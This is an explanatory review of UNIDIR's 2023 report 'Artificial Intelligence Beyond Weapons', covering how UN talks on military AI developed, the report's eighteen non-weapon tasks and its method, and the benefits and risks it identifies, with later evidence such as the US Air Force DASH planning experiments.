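# UNIDIR's 2023 report "Artificial Intelligence Beyond Weapons"

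## Why UN talks on military AI centred on weapons, and how the report was made (to October 2023)

In October 2023 the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), an autonomous, voluntarily funded UN institute in Geneva, published *Artificial Intelligence Beyond Weapons* by Sarah Grand-Clément, a researcher there. The report, written mainly for diplomats who work on disarmament, covers what artificial intelligence (AI) can do for armed forces apart from selecting and attacking targets, such as planning, sifting intelligence, moving supplies and training people. Grand-Clément lists 18 such tasks, sets out what experts thought AI could do in each of them at the time and by 2035, and finds that most of the worries diplomats already had about AI in weapons apply to these tasks too. She concludes that international talks on military AI, and national defence strategies, should cover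 every task in an operation and not only the last ones before a strike. She also observes that AI in planning or analysis is less visible than AI in a weapon, so decision makers may find it less controversial and armed forces may be more likely to adopt it.

### A question that entered the UN through a weapons treaty

The argument was needed because UN discussion of military AI had begun with one kind of weapon. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2016), a campaign by non-governmental organisations for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, the UN Human Rights Council was the first UN body where these weapons came up, in May 2013. That November, the states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts or bans particular weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately, agreed to discuss them under that treaty. The states called the subject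 lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) and have never agreed on a definition. UNODA's *Overview of the issue of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2023), an informal note by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, describes them broadly as weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention.

Three informal meetings of experts followed between 2014 and 2016, as UNODA's *Timeline of LAWS in the CCW* records, and at the end of 2016 the states set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). The decision, which the United Nations' *Final report* (2017) reproduces, ties the group to emerging technologies "in the area of" LAWS and to the objectives and purposes of the convention. This wording largely explains the narrow agenda. A body under a weapons treaty can ask whether a weapon needs new rules, which Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence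 and international peace and security*, describe as the group's guiding question. Software that schedules lorries or summarises intelligence reports is not obviously within its remit.

Within those limits, the talks came to focus on human control. *The Human Element In Decisions About The Use Of Force* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020) lists the different things states had proposed to keep under human control: weapons, their critical functions, attacks, the targeting process and the final decision to use force. Most states agreed that control should mean more than a chance to call off an attack at the last moment, but states could not agree on how to define it.

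Grand-Clément quotes this list as evidence that the group dealt with the use of force and little else. The list is somewhat wider than that, since targeting includes a good deal of preparation. Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, had already argued that any analysis of human control should start from military targeting practice, because that is where people exercise it. The debate on autonomous weapons could therefore have extended to earlier tasks, but the group's mandate gave it little reason to go as far as logistics or training. The group met twice in 2023, in March and May. The conclusions summarised in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* still concern weapon systems and the duty of states to comply with international law throughout the systems' life cycle.

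Some people connected with the UN had tried to broaden the discussion. In August 2019 the disarmament office and two American research organisations, the Stimson Center and the Stanley Center, held a two-day workshop at UN headquarters. The resulting publication, UNODA's *The Militarization of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), covers decision aids, intelligence gathering, equipment maintenance and logistics. The participants called discussion of military AI beyond LAWS "nascent and, indeed, underdeveloped". Four years later the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), a foundation that trains officials and diplomats, published *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, which similarly describes the discussions so far as "limited and disjointed".

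### Signs of a wider agenda in 2023

Grand-Clément cites several signs that the focus on weapons was changing. The one closest to her subject was the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held outside the UN. The Netherlands hosted it with South Korea in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023. The Government of the Netherlands (2023) counted some 2,000 delegates from governments, companies, universities and civil society.

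The organisers had decided in advance how the summit's work would differ from the GGE's. The Government of the Netherlands' *Call for Proposals* (2022) left concerns about LAWS to "the appropriate fora" and announced a summit on the use of force "and the related steps and decision-making leading to that". Its examples included weapon systems, intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR), data analysis, and command and control. The non-weapon examples cover much of what UNIDIR would map a year later, but not logistics or training.

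Fifty-seven states agreed on a joint call to action, including every permanent member of the Security Council except Russia, according to GCSP's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* (2023). In the call (REAIM, 2023), the participants observe that armed forces are increasing their use of AI "across a range of applications and contexts", and they pledge to work to keep humans responsible and accountable for decisions. They also warn that a state that adopts AI too late may fall behind militarily, while one that adopts it before testing it enough may cause unintended harm. The call is not binding. The participants "invite", "encourage" and "welcome", and they set no limit on any particular use.

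In *A New Agenda for Peace*, a UN policy brief released in July 2023, Secretary-General António Guterres addressed autonomous weapons and other military AI under separate headings. He asked states to conclude a treaty by 2026 that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate all others. For military applications of AI more broadly, he asked them to develop norms, rules and principles through a multilateral process, but set no legal form or deadline. He was still calling on states to negotiate about military AI as a whole, not only about weapons.

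The Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI on 18 July 2023, at the initiative of the United Kingdom. Grand-Clément counts it as another sign that the discussion was widening, and the topics raised partly support this. According to the UN's press account, *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres spoke of disinformation, cyberattacks on infrastructure and peacekeepers, and the interaction between AI and nuclear weapons. But when Council members discussed military uses, many returned to autonomous weapons and stressed human decision-making. Ecuador and Ghana warned about such weapons, and Brazil invoked "meaningful human control", the phrase diplomats use for the idea that people must understand a system well enough, and have enough influence over it, to answer for what it does. The meeting is therefore weak evidence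 that diplomats were ready to talk about supply planning or intelligence analysis. REAIM is better evidence, but it was not a UN process.

### From broad surveys to specific tasks

People who wanted to widen the talks could already draw on several surveys. Niklas Masuhr wrote *AI in Military Enabling Applications* (2019) for the Center for Security Studies in Zurich, and Kelley Sayler wrote *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2020) for the US Congressional Research Service. Forrest Morgan and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Together, these and similar works covered cyber operations, logistics planning, ISR and data analysis.

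Grand-Clément objects that such accounts stay general. A reader learns that AI can help with "analysis", but not what is analysed or at which point in an operation. She instead lists tasks first and then asks what AI can do for each one. Much of her material is the same, since she took the tasks partly from Masuhr and Sayler and used all three surveys again for the capabilities. The arrangement is new, and it has some value for a negotiator because a rule has to apply to an identifiable activity.

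### The targeting process, upstream and downstream

She sorts the tasks by starting from the targeting process, the sequence of steps that leads to an attack. Her version, taken from Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, has six phases: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. When an army hunts a mobile rocket launcher, for example, its analysts notice signs of one in satellite images (find), work out exactly where it is (fix) and follow it when it moves (track). Staff officers decide whether to attack it, with which weapon and at what risk to people nearby (target). A crew fires (engage). Afterwards, the analysts check what the strike hit and whether the army needs to strike again (assess).

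Grand-Clément calls target selection and target engagement downstream tasks, and the tasks that come before them upstream tasks. For example, software that works out the best route for a fuel convoy performs an upstream task, while a drone that selects a vehicle and attacks it without further orders performs downstream tasks.

Upstream tasks include some with an indirect effect on lethality, and Grand-Clément defines weapons narrowly, as the means of delivering lethal force. A program that feeds into a decision to kill therefore stays within her scope as long as it does not deliver the force itself. Some of her 18 tasks are so close to target selection that they are hard to separate from it. The word "upstream" also reflects part of her argument, that early errors affect the people who act later. An officer with full control over whether to fire may still be acting on false information about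 who is in the building.

### What the report leaves out

The study excludes the engage and assess phases, the daily administration of armed forces (such as personnel management, payroll and fraud detection), and emergency medical care during and after a mission. Grand-Clément does not present her list as complete or as reflecting any country's doctrine.

She also declines to define AI, saying that no agreed definition exists and that choosing one might limit the discussion. This is defensible in a paper meant to open a conversation, but readers often cannot tell whether an entry refers to a conventional program that optimises routes or to a system that has learned from data, and the two fail in quite different ways.

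The report covers what is technically feasible. It leaves out what armed forces actually use, because that depends on money, staff, infrastructure and willingness, and this is its most important omission for later readers. Grand-Clément assumes, without rating the capabilities individually, that each technology has reached or will reach at least level 7 on the usual technology readiness scale, which means that someone has demonstrated a prototype in an operational environment. She included future capabilities that experts thought "fairly certain" or "likely" to emerge by about 2035, a date she considered near enough for realistic forecasts and far enough away for slow military procurement to have brought some change.

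### How Grand-Clément gathered the evidence

The work began with a literature review and interviews in 2022. Former members of the military, representatives of UN member states and technical specialists checked the list of tasks and the areas where AI might apply. Grand-Clément dates these interviews to September 2022 in the text, but her footnotes date one to July and another to October. At a workshop in October 2022, people from technical, military and research backgrounds debated the applications and their effects, and she names nine of the participants. In August and September 2023 she held further interviews to refine and validate the entries on AI capabilities, and she names three of the interviewees, Joel Brynielsson, Thomas Grohs and Martin Hagström.

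These sources overlap. Andrew Lohn attended the workshop and co-wrote the RAND survey. Peter Svenmarck, another participant, was lead author of a 2018 NATO paper that was also used for the entries on capabilities. Jason Lin took part in the workshop and later reviewed the report, and Stefan Nievelstein was both an interviewee and a reviewer. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, but it means that agreement between the literature, the experts and the reviewers counts for less than it would if the three groups were unconnected.

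The Czech Republic, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Microsoft funded the UNIDIR programme behind the report. They also supported a companion study published the same month. *AI and International Security* (Puscas, 2023) classifies the risks AI poses to international security rather than its military uses. Two of the funders had a visible stake in the subject. The Netherlands was promoting the same widening of the debate through REAIM, and UNODA recorded that a contributor to the 2019 workshop papers named Microsoft among the companies that build AI tools and offer them to the military. Grand-Clément repeatedly warns against overestimating AI, however, and there is little sign that Microsoft's commercial interest shaped her findings.

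A study built this way can show what informed people considered feasible and reveal concerns that a review of published work would miss. But nobody measured how often armed forces use a given capability, or whether using it makes them faster, more accurate or more careful with civilians, so the study cannot establish either. Its record of opinion is also coarse, because Grand-Clément reports the consensus view and marks dissent with phrases such as "some experts", without numbers. Readers cannot tell whether half the group disputed a forecast or only one person did.

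OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, after the workshop and about nine months before the validation interviews. It made large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text to produce text of their own, familiar to the general public. In the footnotes, Grand-Clément reports that experts disagreed about whether AI could already extract the key points from collected data, write reports automatically and send messages to the right people, or would only be able to do so later. She attributes the uncertainty to recent advances in language models. She also notes that the pace of these advances had brought forward the point at which AI could propose courses of action to a commander. Her judgements about work with language are therefore probably based mostly on a few conversations in the late summer of 2023, whereas those about sensors, supplies and simulation drew on a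 full workshop.

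## The report's list of eighteen military tasks and what AI could do in them

Grand-Clément sorts her 18 tasks into four areas. Command and control (C2) covers decision-making in an operation, though she includes only the analysis and planning behind a decision. Information management means collecting, processing and passing on information, and includes defending military networks against cyberattack. Logistics means moving, supplying and monitoring people and equipment, and training means preparing personnel. Of the 118 entries in her tables of current and future capabilities, more than three quarters belong to C2 and information management.

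| Area | Tasks | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Command and control | 1. Analyse targets; 2. Choose weapons and do the weaponeering; 3. Assess weapon capabilities and effects; 4. Estimate collateral damage and ways to reduce risk; 5. Plan the mission; 6. Plan for contingencies; 7. Plan and adapt manoeuvres; 8. Assess the campaign's impact | 48 |
| Information management | 9. Clean, filter and fuse ISR data; 10. Analyse ISR data; 11. Analyse own, friendly and adversary capabilities; 12. Analyse the environment; 13. Synthesise key points; 14. Disseminate information along the chain of command; 15. Manage information and communication security | 45 |
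| Logistics | 16. Support deployment; 17. Assess the effectiveness of people and equipment | 15 |
| Training | 18. Carry out training and simulation | 10 |

Weaponeering, in task 2, means working out what kind and quantity of weapon will have the desired effect on a target. Collateral damage, in task 4, is harm to civilians and civilian objects. Grand-Clément numbers the tasks only for convenience. They aren't ranked or in a fixed order, and either a general's staff or a small unit might carry them out.

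### Four tasks in 2023 and 2035

Target analysis (task 1) has the longest list, with 13 entries. By 2023, software could map an adversary's network from the way its members communicate. For example, if most messages to a group of rocket launchers pass through one vehicle, that vehicle is probably a command post, and destroying it may matter more than destroying any single launcher. Other entries cover recognising people, buildings and military vehicles in images, including those an army should avoid hitting. The list also includes reading satellite radar data in bad weather.

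Experts expected that by 2035 software would move from describing an adversary to advising on what to do about one. It would recommend courses of action (alternative plans for a commander to choose between) and simulate their possible results. It would give more help with red teaming, in which people look for flaws in their own side's plan. It would also give a quick initial assessment of whether an action violates the law, before a military lawyer considers it.

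Fusing ISR data (task 9) comes before much of the other analysis. In 2023, software could turn flat images into a three-dimensional model, but combining data from different kinds of sensor was harder. For example, a satellite might photograph a lorry while a radar picks up something moving nearby and a receiver detects a radio signal. Fusion software has to match the three observations in time and place and determine whether they come from one vehicle or several. Experts expected AI to do this by 2035 across the electromagnetic spectrum, from ultraviolet to radio waves, creating a "common operating picture", a view shared by everyone in an operation. The software could then flag departures from the plan and give earlier warning of new developments. Grand-Clément describes the fusion of intelligence from all sources as still "partial" in 2035.

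Support of deployment (task 16), a logistics task, covers acquiring equipment, transporting it along with the troops, and protecting the force. AI could already work out the best route and means of transport for a mission, given the terrain and traffic. Experts expected that by 2035 it would better forecast what units would need, based on past use and current stocks, and would optimise whole supply chains and warn when something ran low. Grand-Clément also lists more modest uses, such as scheduling staff rotations and spotting cracks in propellers from photographs.

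These forecasts are among the easiest to believe, because businesses do similar things. Military logistics often adapts civilian AI for transport and inventory, according to *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and its Implications for International Peace and Security* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025), a later UNIDIR study that Grand-Clément co-wrote. But conditions in war are harsher, and a unit's fuel use in exercises may be a poor guide to its needs in combat.

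AI's role in training and simulation (task 18) was also expected to grow. In 2023, AI could supply opponents for an exercise and match their difficulty to the trainee's competence. Experts expected that by 2035 it would predict adversaries' decisions better, design and run entire war games, and help devise tactics for missions. Training would then be close to planning, and Grand-Clément also lists AI-generated war games under contingency planning (task 6) and automated participants in war games under target analysis. An army could therefore introduce a program to teach officers and later use it to prepare a real attack, which matters if governments treat training software as low-risk.

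### What qualified, and where the experts disagreed

Grand-Clément assumed that every entry met her minimum requirement, a prototype demonstrated in an operational environment. That assumption is easy to accept for a route planner but harder to interpret for a program that predicts how an enemy commander will behave, since it could run throughout an exercise and still predict badly. The tables are therefore a better guide to what someone could build than to how reliably it would work.

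At least one entry may not meet the bar for inclusion. Some experts thought AI was unlikely to be able to simulate future outcomes from target analysis in the near future, and Grand-Clément records their doubt in a footnote but keeps the entry. She also describes simulations of collateral damage in almost the same words under two tasks, but appears to treat them as feasible in 2023 for assessing a weapon's effects (task 3) and as a future capability for choosing a weapon (task 2). There may be a technical reason for the difference, but she does not give one.

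She attaches doubts or qualifications to eight of the 118 entries. Four of these are only about how soon AI could do work such as writing reports or recommending courses of action, and reflect the uncertainty over language models. The experts also disagreed about when two other uses would be possible. Most thought AI could already strengthen cybersecurity, for instance by detecting anomalies, but they were more divided on AI-generated war games.

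Grand-Clément is more doubtful about legal advice. She notes that it may be extremely difficult to computerise because the analysis and argument behind it are complex, and she presents the software as a lower-level aid that should not replace military lawyers. A program can fairly easily compare a planned strike with a list of protected buildings, but it is harder to judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military gain. Persi Paoli and colleagues are more hopeful on this point, suggesting that AI, if used correctly, could combine data on blast radius, population density and timing to advise whether a strike would comply with international humanitarian law.

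### How Grand-Clément turned the list into percentages

To compare the four areas, Grand-Clément sorted the entries by the kind of ability they require. She used five categories:

- Reasoning is turning data into knowledge or inferring facts from data.
- Perception is mapping the surroundings through images, sound and other sensors.
- Communication is handling or producing written and spoken language.
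- Planning is designing and carrying out a strategy to reach a goal.
- Learning is predicting, adapting and improving from experience without explicit programming.

She gave each entry one or two categories. Analysing whether vehicles can cross a piece of terrain, for example, counted as both perception and reasoning. She then added up the categories for all the tasks in an area, converted the totals into percentages and drew one diagram for current capabilities and another for future ones. She did all the coding herself, twice, then compared the results and adjusted them where necessary. This checked her own consistency, but it would have taken a second coder to show whether other people would read the definitions in the same way.

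Grand-Clément does not list the codes entry by entry, so this table uses a short task, task 14 (the dissemination of information), to show how the arithmetic works. The codes are illustrative, not hers, and they ignore the division between current and future capabilities.

| Entry in task 14 | Illustrative code |
|---|---|
| Filter out irrelevant information | Reasoning |
| Aggregate information | Reasoning |
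| Write reports automatically | Reasoning and communication |
| Send messages to the relevant people | Communication |

Reasoning appears three times and communication twice, so reasoning has 60 per cent of the total and communication 40 per cent. If the last entry were split into sending written messages and sending voice messages, communication would also appear three times and each would have 50 per cent, although the technology would be the same.

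In the full calculation, six other tasks would dilute this effect, but training includes only task 18. Its percentages are based on that task's ten entries, which can produce at most 20 codes, so moving one code to another category shifts the result by at least five percentage points. The shift is larger once the entries are divided between the two diagrams. Grand-Clément also lists "simulations and extrapolations of future outcomes", with small variations, under six different tasks, and each appearance adds to the count.

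The categories overlap. Grand-Clément adapted them from *AI Watch. Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Samoili, López Cobo and colleagues, 2020), a report by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Samoili and colleagues drew up their taxonomy from 55 policy, research and market documents to help the Commission monitor AI research and industry in Europe. They call its domains "not disjoint" and say they did not intend a rigid classification. Much computer vision and language processing, for instance, uses machine learning. A program that recognises tanks in photographs could reasonably count as perception, learning or reasoning, so a coder limited to two categories has to leave one out.

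Grand-Clément's five categories correspond to the five domains that Samoili and colleagues call "core". She left out their three other domains: services, ethics and philosophy, and "integration and interaction". The last includes robotics and automated vehicles, and its omission is consistent with the task list, where none of the 15 logistics entries is a self-driving supply vehicle.

### Gradual improvement, and a dependence on data

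Reasoning and learning stand out among the future capabilities. Grand-Clément finds that this matches the individual entries, many of which involve combining data, making predictions and running simulations. The match is not very surprising, because her definition of reasoning covers almost anything an analyst's software does and her definition of learning includes prediction. The percentages are best treated as a rough summary of the tables, since the codes come from the same entries and add no separate evidence.

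She also finds that most of the future capabilities improve on existing ones, mainly by using more data, or more kinds of data, and reasoning about it better. In Task 4, for example, AI in 2023 could calculate basic patterns of civilian life, such as traffic trends, and experts expected it to distinguish between demographic groups by 2035. Fewer capabilities are wholly new, though modelling the rooms and hallways of a particular building may be, since nothing similar appears among the earlier entries for that task.

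Grand-Clément infers that we should not expect revolutions in military AI in the near term, at least for these 18 tasks. As a partial exception, she suggests that generative AI, which produces text and other content, might play an important role as it matures and developers combine it with predictive systems.

The method made this conclusion likely. Grand-Clément included only capabilities that experts considered fairly certain or likely, which ruled out most surprises. Counting entries also gives a small refinement the same weight as a change that could reorganise a headquarters. Her more practical point, that armed forces need new procurement rules, tests and training even for gradual improvements, is more convincing and does not depend on the count.

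Her last finding applies to all four areas. AI helps armed forces deal with large amounts of data, but it needs accurate and complete data to work, along with sensors, computing power and connections between systems. A route planner will send a convoy towards a ruined bridge if the engineers' report is in a database that the planner cannot read. Grand-Clément wonders whether data problems receive enough attention compared with AI itself, and warns that armed forces may never use some feasible capabilities.

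### Whether the tasks are really "beyond weapons"

Although the report is titled "Artificial Intelligence Beyond Weapons", tasks 1 to 4 deal with finding targets, choosing weapons, predicting their effects and estimating the harm to civilians. They account for 29 of the 118 entries, about a quarter. Grand-Clément excludes target selection and defines upstream tasks as those that come before it, but parts of tasks 1 and 2 seem to come after it. Her description of task 1, "identifying the most relevant targets", is hard to distinguish from target selection. One entry in that task is an aid for checking whether "the selected targets" fit the objectives and the rules of engagement, which implies that the targets have already been selected. Task 2, weaponeering, also starts from a given target.

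Some entries fall outside the scope the report sets elsewhere. It excludes the assess phase but lists battle damage assessment under task 8. It also excludes emergency medical care but lists basic triage of injured or unwell personnel under task 17.

She answers most of this by saying that the list is a tool for discussion and that her scope openly includes tasks that feed into a decision to kill. That is a fair defence of tasks 1 to 4, because a strict boundary would have left some of the software that matters most to civilians out of a report meant to widen the debate. It does not explain the battle damage and triage entries, though these are minor slips.

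The more serious problem is that only three of the 18 tasks involve supply or training, which weakens the report's argument that concerns about AI in weapons extend to upstream tasks. Few diplomats would be surprised that these concerns apply to software that helps choose targets. They would learn more from examples in supply or training.

In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) similarly separate software that recommends targets from AI in weapon systems, classing it as decision support. However, they discuss it apart from intelligence processing because each has distinct problems, and they argue that a criticism of one type of system does not always apply to another. If they are right, "upstream" is a useful category for setting an agenda but a poor basis for rules, since it groups software that recommends people as targets with software that schedules lorries.

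UNIDIR has since widened its list. A later study by Persi Paoli and colleagues names six groups of military applications. Four largely match the areas in the 2023 report: command and control, information and intelligence, logistics and support, and training and simulation. The fifth, advanced autonomy, includes uncrewed systems that can keep working when communications fail, and weapon systems in which a person still decides whether to fire. It also includes offensive cyber capabilities and information operations, whereas Grand-Clément had included only cyber defence. The sixth covers other organisational functions, including personnel management, medical support, finance and procurement. Grand-Clément had excluded administration and emergency medical care, but the later study treats such functions as part of a force's ability to mobilise, and therefore as possible targets for an adversary.

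Grand-Clément's 2023 list was meant to show what happens before a strike, while the 2025 list by Persi Paoli and colleagues covers the whole military domain, which in some countries includes policing, border security and disaster relief. The six groups in the 2025 list remove most of the boundary problems, but they are much more general, with a few paragraphs on each and no separate forecasts for 2035. The 2025 list mentions target analysis and mission planning, for example, but the 2023 tables give more detail on how AI might help an officer choose a munition.

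## The benefits and risks the report found, and what later experiments show

Grand-Clément asked her experts what AI could do and how it would affect armed forces. She identified five benefits and ten challenges from their answers. Most were much the same across command, information management, logistics and training, because they came from the use of AI in general.

### Five benefits, and the risks that come with them

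AI could analyse more data than people can read, which might make assessments more accurate, reduce casualties and give earlier warning of a conflict. It could speed up analysis and the flow of information between units. It could also test a plan against many scenarios, detect when events depart from the plan and suggest alternatives. It could make forces safer by detecting cyberattacks, worn equipment and health problems among personnel. It could save staff time too, and experts expected fewer costly errors in logistics and smaller planning staffs in battalions and brigades.

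Several of these benefits have a matching risk in Grand-Clément's list. AI can help defend a network, but attackers can also corrupt the AI itself. Deep learning, the method behind most recent AI, may suggest scenarios that nobody foresaw, but she warns that AI in a war game may only repeat what is already known. The saving in staff is the most awkward case, because a brigade that relies on AI to cut its planning staff has fewer people to check the plans and fewer who could take over if the system failed.

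### Ten challenges, from poor data to lost skills

Grand-Clément sorts the challenges into outside conditions that hamper AI, concerns about AI itself, and harmful effects of using it, but she does not say exactly where each one belongs. Poor data is clearly an outside condition. The concerns about AI itself include outputs nobody can explain, reasoning unlike a person's, and exposure to attack. The harmful effects include overreliance, loss of skills, friction between allies, consequences nobody can yet foresee, and a faster operational tempo (the pace at which a force observes, decides and acts). The remaining challenge, how much human control a supposedly low-risk task needs, could be a concern about AI itself or an effect of using it.

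An AI system can make mistakes because of the data it was trained on or the data it receives during an operation. Software trained to recognise vehicles from desert photographs may miss the same vehicles in snow. Even a well-trained system can mislead its users if information reaches it late. For example, yesterday's map of civilian movement may show an empty street where a market has since opened.

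The "black box" problem, in which a program does not explain its outputs, is familiar from the debate on weapons, but Grand-Clément's experts also raised it for maintenance and estimates of collateral damage. If a program recommends replacing a helicopter's gearbox without giving a reason, the mechanic cannot tell whether it is responding to real wear or a faulty sensor, and has to either trust the recommendation or ignore it. An officer who receives an estimate of two civilian deaths has the same difficulty if the program does not show whether it assumed that a nearby school was empty. Grand-Clément adds that the more advanced capabilities, such as predicting behaviour, are the hardest to explain.

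An adversary can exploit a system without breaking it. For example, an intruder could alter stock records so that supply software sends spare parts to the wrong depots, and the army might blame ordinary mistakes for weeks. Grand-Clément notes that the effects of false data may be delayed, and that they range from slower logistics to errors in analysis on which lives depend.

Overreliance on AI can change what a force knows as well as what it decides. If patrols come to record only what the software can process, they may count vehicles but stop writing down what shopkeepers tell them. Automatic summaries can remove more of the local context. Grand-Clément also cites research on airline pilots whose flying skills declined with automation, and her experts feared that planning skills would decline in the same way. If a headquarters then lost electricity or computing power, its staff would have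 to plan by hand after years without practice. The pilot research makes this plausible, but it is not direct evidence about staff officers.

Allied armies with different data or algorithms may receive different recommendations for the same operation, and someone then has to decide which to follow. One of the armies may also not accept the use of AI for that task.

### From a shortage of data to rules for handling it

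In 2024, Grand-Clément returned to the problem of data with Yasmin Afina, a UNIDIR colleague who had reviewed the 2023 report. In *Bytes and Battles*, a paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, they treat data as a point where governments can intervene. They distinguish eleven data practices, from collection and labelling to transfer and deletion, which is useful because each can fail separately. An army may clean its supply records thoroughly and then let them go out of date, so the paper lists later upkeep, or "data hygiene", as a separate practice.

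They also explain why testing needs good data as much as training does. Developers need examples that represent the conditions in which a force will use the system, and inputs designed to fool it. After each change to the software, they need to repeat earlier tests to check that its performance has not worsened. This partly fills the gap on reliability in the 2023 tables.

Afina and Grand-Clément look to civilian law for lessons. They point out that the European Union's data protection regulation allows exceptions for defence only where these are necessary and proportionate, so each exception needs its own justification. None of the UN data governance initiatives they mention focuses on military AI. A year later, Kot, Nebe and Taddeo (2025) found in *Ethical, legal, and social challenges of data economy in defence* that the literature still overlooked how armed forces should collect, curate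 and give access to battlefield data.

### The argument for governing upstream uses

Grand-Clément gives three reasons for a wider debate: upstream tasks raise concerns like those about weapons, their results shape later decisions to use force, and people may dispute upstream AI less because it is less visible.

These problems resemble those of AI in weapons, but more in name than in cause. For example, Wood and colleagues discuss using AI for aircraft maintenance. Aircraft that crash may leave no data behind, so the software learns mostly from faults that aircraft survived. It may also keep recommending full maintenance in a war of attrition, when a force may prefer to do the minimum on aircraft it expects to lose soon. Missing data and changed conditions affect weapons too, but requiring a person to approve every strike, a common proposal for weapons, would not supply the missing crash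 data.

The claim that early tasks shape later ones is strongest for tasks close to the strike. An officer weighing an attack against the expected harm to civilians depends directly on the damage estimate. A fuel forecast affects which units can move, but there are usually more chances to correct it before anyone dies. Grand-Clément accepts that upstream uses may not have the same consequences for escalation and loss of life.

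She suggests only that low visibility may ease adoption, and gives no case in which it did. Later statements support part of her point. *Submission to the UNSG on Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, by the Canadian peace organisation Project Ploughshares, says that international discussions have not sufficiently addressed decision-support systems, which analyse information or recommend options to a human decision-maker. It also says there is little transparency about their use. According to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026), UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, told a UN press conference on 20 October 2026 that AI was entering early warning, information gathering and reconnaissance, and that it was hard to tell at which point people were losing control. However, the software that reportedly recommended targets in Gaza also counted as decision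 support and became highly controversial, so low visibility may delay a dispute without preventing one.

The argument therefore justifies the shared discussion Grand-Clément asks for more than it justifies a shared set of rules. She also raises, but does not answer, the question of how to decide that a task is "low risk". She doubts that a task's place in the sequence is enough, and examples support her doubt. A summary of reports that omits a line about families sheltering in a depot could contribute to their deaths, even though summarising looks like clerical work. A ship's automatic gun that fires at an incoming missile performs a downstream task, but on the open sea it may endanger no civilians. It would make more sense to ask how much harm a wrong output could do and whether anyone would notice the error in time. By that test, a fuel forecast that drivers can compare with their gauges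 needs less supervision than a damage estimate that nobody can check before the strike.

### Plans by AI and plans by staff

Grand-Clément did not accept all the benefits her experts described. They expected AI to speed up communication along the whole chain of command, but the capabilities she listed for this, such as filtering information and writing reports, did not seem advanced enough. Even if software writes a report in a second, a busy officer may not read it for an hour. She also thought it was perhaps unrealistic, at least in the near term, to expect AI to analyse data more accurately than people or develop better tactics. In a later UNIDIR study, Persi Paoli and colleagues (2025) are less cautious and state that AI improves the speed and quality of decision-making in command and control.

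In 2025, the US Air Force tested AI for planning in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In DASH 2, six industry teams and one military team had two weeks to build tools that choose the best available weapon for a target someone has already identified, which is close to task 2 in Grand-Clément's list. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the tools produced 30 times more options than people working alone, with similar accuracy.

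Major General Robert Claude gave a less favorable account of the same experiment in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), saying that not all the AI plans were viable. The errors were subtle, such as failing to allow for the right sensor in particular weather, and Claude expected that people would have to check the plans themselves for the foreseeable future. He thought developers could reduce the errors if they had more than two weeks.

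DASH 3 followed in September 2025, with American, Canadian and British operators. This time the tools had to produce courses of action that accounted for risk, fuel, time and routes across several domains, such as air and cyberspace. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), an Air Force account of the experiment, reports a much better result for the AI.

| Experiment | People without AI | AI tools |
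|---|---|---|
| DASH 2 | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds; accuracy similar to people's |
| DASH 3 | About 19 minutes; 48 per cent of options viable | Under one minute; 97 per cent of options viable for the best tools |

The human score in DASH 3 may help reconcile the two accounts of DASH 2, because software can make mistakes and still be as accurate as staff officers if their own plans often fail. The score is also relevant to another of Grand-Clément's questions, how to set an acceptable error rate for machines, since people make errors too and it would be unfair to compare software with flawless planning.

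The figures should still be treated with caution, because the Air Force ran the experiments and has an interest in their success. It also compares its best tools with typical human performance and gives no average for the tools. DASH 3 did not fully simulate the weather, which was Claude's example of where the plans in DASH 2 had gone wrong. Staff instead introduced airfield closures and delays by hand. The organisers watched for hallucinations, the false statements that language models sometimes produce, and observed none.

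Even so, the experiments support the benefits Grand-Clément lists for planning and speed of analysis, and they weaken her doubts about whether AI could soon outperform people. Experts had expected AI to produce courses of action spanning several domains by 2035, and prototypes were doing so in 2025. DASH provides no such evidence on communication along the chain of command, so her doubt about that remains. It also provides little evidence on friction between allies, because the operators from the three countries worked in one experiment and did not bring rival national systems.

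### Who sets the tempo

Some experts feared that AI would speed up operations until people could no longer keep up. Grand-Clément was sceptical, arguing that people will still set the pace and can choose to slow it down, unless armed forces remove them from the process altogether. Experts also told her that the effect would depend on the situation, since a deliberate strike and a fast-moving battle differ in scope and complexity.

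Geiss sounded much more worried at his press conference three years later, where he said AI was "on track to crowding out human decision-making". According to Global Issues' *AI on track to ‘crowd out’ human decision-making in warfare* (2026), a reprint of the UN News story, he warned that AI was shortening the time between identifying a target and striking it, and was letting forces attack unprecedented numbers of targets each day. He said the opacity of many of these systems also raises the risk of error and unintended escalation. The Arms Control Association's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* reports that many participants at a three-day UN meeting in 2026 voiced similar concerns about the time left for human judgement.

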